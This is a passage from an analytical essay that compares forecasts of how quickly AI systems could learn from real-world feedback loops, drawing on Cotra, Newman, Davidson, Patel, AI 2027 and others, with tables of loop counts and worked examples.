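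Cotra has since come to expect faster progress. She moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 in the 2020 report to 2040 in an update two years later, partly because she found training on short horizons more plausible than before. By her 2025 conversation with Narayanan, she worried that a very general system might need almost no practice beyond simulation and use inside AI companies.

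According to the website AI Productivity, she predicted in 2026 that by the end of the year AI would manage software tasks that take people more than 100 hours. She also argued that a month-long software project is usually dozens of smaller tasks that agents can do in parallel. If so, a developer could often judge those tasks before the whole project is finished, and the effective horizon would be much shorter than a month.

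### One bit of learning per month

Newman doubts that long projects divide so neatly. In Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, published in August 2025, he wrote, "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress", which Ord later quoted in his Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay. Like Ord, Newman counts roughly one bit per pass-or-fail attempt. That rate is workable when attempts take seconds or minutes, but at one attempt a month, the model gets about 12 bits a year.

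He gives this as one reason learning from few examples may matter more for longer tasks, but he gives no date. He also explains that splitting up a project would lose useful knowledge. When he finishes one part of a large program, he may have found a handy way to test the code, or had one of twenty small insights that eventually lead him to rethink the design. If a separate agent does that part and the developer then discards its memory, nobody keeps that knowledge.

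He is also not convinced that copies of a model could pool what they learn. A copy that has worked as an accountant and one that has worked as a therapist will have changed in different ways, and combining their networks may not produce a model that can do both jobs. The accountant copy will also have learned clients' private details, which the developer would have to keep out of the shared model.

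The difficulty of combining networks arises only if each copy has changed its own weights. Cursor avoids it by pooling the records of many sessions and training a single model on them, though it still has to deal with privacy. R1-Zero's correctness rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits. At one bit a month per copy, collecting that many would take a single copy 440,000 years. With pooled records, it would take ten thousand copies 44 years and a million copies a little over five months. But the million copies would complete only five or six loops in that time, compared with R1-Zero's 650, so they would have far fewer chances to build on what earlier versions had learned.

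The month may also be too long. Newman seems to mean the time a person would need, and an AI system might do the same work in hours. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take people years or even decades, if the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. For 90% reliability, it forecasts tasks that would take people hours or days.

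A task's length alone is therefore a weak reason to expect slow learning. Newman's arithmetic fits best when most of the month is spent waiting for other people, such as a customer who has to approve a design.

### Limits without a number

In their remark about drug trials, Silver and Sutton apply the possible "natural brake on the pace of potential AI self-improvement" only to advances that depend on physical experience, and they list it among the safety benefits of learning from experience. A few paragraphs earlier, they suggest that AI agents running their own experiments could develop new materials, drugs and technologies at an unprecedented pace.

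The two statements are compatible. If a trial takes two years, a developer can complete at most one loop in that time, but AI could design thousands of candidate drugs and select the most promising ones for simultaneous trials. Silver and Sutton also propose that agents learn models of the world. A health assistant might use such a model to predict how a user's heart rate would respond before it recommended a gym. If those predictions were accurate, the assistant would need fewer slow trials.

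Narayanan also gives no number for his speed limit. He told Cotra that AI can learn to handle unusual cases without engineers writing code for each one, but that much of this learning will have to happen on real tasks inside real organisations. He considers the claim too imprecise for a yes-or-no forecasting question, and would rather test it by comparing a set of indicators with the predictions of rival worldviews. He does expect AI to transform the economy gradually, over decades.

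That forecast covers adoption as well as learning. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the use of AI in safety-critical work lags decades behind its invention. Cotra told Narayanan that they were asking almost opposite questions. She said AI will take a long time to replace people in every job, because that depends on the most cautious adopters in fields such as medicine and law. She was more interested in where the first explosive consequences might appear, especially harmful ones that regulation would not slow. We can't answer both questions with a single count of loops, because a model might complete one loop a year in the slowest job and thousands in the fastest.

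By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expected AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but the speed of the effects to depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. Their example is medicine, where clinical trials take years. They also ask whether drug testing could become faster, and what prevents drugs from being tested in computer simulations. A simulated trial is a proxy for a real one, so part of their programme is to look for the shortcuts that forecasters who expect rapid change already assume exist.

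### Daily updates and recorded workers

Of the fast forecasts, AI 2027 gives the clearest cycle time. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, published this scenario in April 2025. In it, a fictional company trains a model called Agent-2 every day on data that the previous day's version produced. One of the scenario's authors, apparently Daniel Kokotajlo, summarised the path to that point in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website. The developer adds a round of training every week, and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data from real work. The process starts as a clumsy fix in early 2027, and better methods replace it around the middle of the year.

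Whether Agent-2's daily updates are also closed loops depends on the data. Much of its practice consists of video games, coding challenges and research tasks. Many of these can produce a result within a day, so 365 updates a year could be close to 365 loops. If the data comes from real work whose results take 30 days to arrive, only about 12 loops fit in a year, even with daily updates.

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel predicted a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" once copies of a model can learn on the job as people do and combine what they learn. He argued that one AI would then in effect be learning every job in the world. He gave on-the-job learning of this kind even odds of arriving by 2032. He was pessimistic about progress before then, noting that an AI might have to work on a computer task for two hours before anyone could tell whether the result was correct.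 He guessed that if progress had stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared.

In the comment, Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028. He and Patel disagreed mainly about the order of events. Kokotajlo expected AI to speed up AI research first, after which a method that might otherwise have taken until 2032 would arrive within months. Learning from deployment would then result from the intelligence explosion, so its absence today would not delay the start of the explosion.

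In a reply to the same essay, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that current models' weaknesses as learners, such as poor judgement of their own work, differ from people's only in degree. He also noted that a model that matched the best human learners, using a similar amount of computation, could learn far more than a person does in a lifetime. A human lifetime of learning takes roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, and he expected developers to use 10^27 on a training run soon, enough for about 3,300 lifetimes.

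Patel returned to the subject in August 2026 in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, where he asks what would happen to safety rules if a developer updated its base model every day on millions of sessions of work. He presents such updates as a possibility and gives no date. He accepts Newman's objection that combining many separately trained versions may be harder than updating one user's version, but he expects developers to solve the problem eventually.

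Davidson's 300 years of recorded work contain no closed loops, and how much an AI could learn from them depends on how efficiently it learns. Suppose a person needs ten years to master a job. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person could get ten years of experience from 1,000 workers in under four days, and one that needed 30 times as much data would have enough after four months. But if Patel's rough figure of a millionth of human efficiency applied, 300 working years of 2,000 hours each would teach the AI only as much as a person learns in 36 minutes.

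Davidson expects a software intelligence explosion to close that gap. In his Forethought essay, he would be surprised if data bottlenecks made the explosion take more than twice as long. He guesses that within a year of the explosion, AI will learn to automate most work in competitive industries.

Davidson expects slower progress where a skill belongs to a single role, because an AI would have to shadow the one person doing the job, and cameras elsewhere wouldn't help. Firms might also refuse to share their data, or allow training only if the resulting model works for them alone. Davidson thinks competition will make it hard for firms to keep refusing outright. Exclusive deals would still slow learning, since each model would learn from only one firm's data.

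Demonstrations may also limit how good the AI gets. Silver and Sutton think imitation can make an AI competent at many tasks but probably can't make it superhuman. Competence may be enough to automate an existing job, since employers find new salespeople useful long before their first annual results. So Davidson's figure supports his forecast about automation better than it would support a forecast of AI that outsells every human.

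### Forecasts based on the speed of research

The AI Futures Project's latest forecast uses different evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They describe this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

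METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. They extrapolate that figure and other measures, such as the share of research tasks that AI performs, and estimate that the superhuman researcher will arrive between February 2027 and mid-2028. None of the methods they list counts rounds of learning from deployment.

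The forecast about white-collar work does need an assumption about learning from deployment. If the superhuman AI researcher arrived in mid-2027 and AI could do all white-collar work by the end of that year, there would be time for at most two feedback loops based on quarterly revenue and none based on annual revenue. AI would have to learn most jobs from existing data, simulation or early signals.

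Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, argues in an interview that people could have very little chance of competing with an AI trained entirely inside a data centre, without real-world practice (Patel, 2026).

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed considerably within a year. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the project's AI 2027 model had. By April, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. METR's report was the biggest reason for the November change. That report is evidence about the pace of AI research, and faster research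 would not shorten the time it takes to observe a year's sales.

Patel changed his forecast at about the same time. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects it by 2030. He still thinks current models are less productive because they lack the ability to learn, as he says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). But he now expects AI to automate AI research first, then use the improved methods to overtake experts in other fields.

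His reason is that AI research often rewards persistence on well-defined problems. A lab can test a new training recipe by running it, without a theory of why it works. He compares this with mathematics, where an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous open questions, in 88 hours. At the time, there was little evidence that AI could ask profound new questions of its own.

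Kapoor and colleagues dispute how far such successes extend. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by AI agents. METR's estimate doesn't resolve this disagreement because, as Patel describes it, the doubling applies to progress on well-scoped tasks. Feedback can arrive within hours or days if AI research consists mostly of such tasks, but it may take months if the research depends on choosing the right questions.

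Dates can also exaggerate these disagreements. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that surpasses every human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which makes the two sound much further apart than those probabilities do.

### The estimates side by side

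Italics mark inferences, and the other entries come from the forecasters. A dash means that the entry plays no explicit part in the forecast.

| Estimate | Cycle | Loops per year | Parallel copies | Proxy | Transfer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Horizons from one second to decades | – | *Limited by cost* | *Included in the effective horizon* | *Could allow training on shorter horizons* | Median of about 2050 for transformative AI |
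| Newman | One month | *12* | Doubts that copies can merge what they learn | Doubts that subtasks are enough | Open question | Slow learning on long projects |
| Silver and Sutton | Length of a physical trial | *0.5 for a two-year trial* | – | Learned estimates of future reward | Learned models of the world | A possible brake on self-improvement |
| Narayanan | No figure | *Few* | Learning may be separate for each sector or firm | – | Strong transfer would count against him | Transformation over decades |
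| Kapoor and colleagues | Years for a clinical trial | *Below 1* | – | Simulated drug tests | *Weak from checkable to open-ended tasks* | Organisations set the pace |
| AI 2027 | One week, later one day | *At most 52, later 365* | *Many* | *Results within a day* | *Strong* | Intelligence explosion in 2027 |
| Davidson | Four months of recording | *None* | 1,000 workers per job | *Human examples replace outcomes* | Strong for algorithms, weak for trained models | Most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion |
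| Patel, August 2026 | One day, as a possibility | *At most 365* | Millions of sessions | *Users' feedback* | *Lessons shared across users* | The leading model pulls further ahead |
| Lifland and colleagues | – | – | – | – | *Strong, for the white-collar forecast* | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

### Where opposed estimates meet

Newman's estimate of 12 loops a year differs from AI 2027's 365 entirely because Newman assumes that each loop takes a month and AI 2027 assumes that it takes a day. If an AI system could do Newman's month-long project, receive a grade and be retrained within a day, the 12 loops would become 365. At 1% per loop, 12 loops would raise performance by 13%, compared with the almost 38-fold rise calculated earlier for 365.

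Neither Davidson nor Narayanan gives figures for a particular job, so comparing them requires a common example. Suppose again that a sales model has to improve by 40 points to be useful. On the slow estimate, it learns only from its own campaigns and gains five points from each 15-month cycle, so it needs ten years. On the fast estimate, it gains all 40 points from four months of recordings, and training, testing and release take another three months, so it needs seven months. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

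| Starting estimate | Assumption changed | Time to gain 40 points |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | None | 10 years |
| Slow | The model trains on booked meetings, at half the gain per loop | 4.3 years |
| Slow | Recordings teach 30 of the 40 points | 3.1 years |
| Slow | Each campaign teaches 20 points instead of 5 | 2.5 years |
| Fast | None | 7 months |
| Fast | The model has to shadow one person for a year | 15 months |
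| Fast | Recordings teach only 30 of the 40 points | 3.1 years |

Both estimates come to 3.1 years if they assume that the model can learn three-quarters of what it needs from recordings. The model then has to run two campaigns of its own to learn the rest.

For this job, a single yearly loop is enough to exceed Davidson's one-year forecast. Even if the AI gained the last ten points from one campaign, the total would be 22 months. His forecast can still hold for most work, but only if the AI can learn most jobs without a slow loop of its own. Narayanan's slower forecast requires that much valuable work involve something important that an AI can't learn from recordings, simulations and early signals, but only by acting and waiting.

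A government could also impose a slow loop on AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the model to be in public use for at least 90 days first.

Patel's rule would allow at most about four generations a year, and fewer once training time is included. It would also give developers three months of experience with real users before each model could help build the next. A three-month wait would slow a fast learner much more than a slow one, according to the delay equation used earlier.
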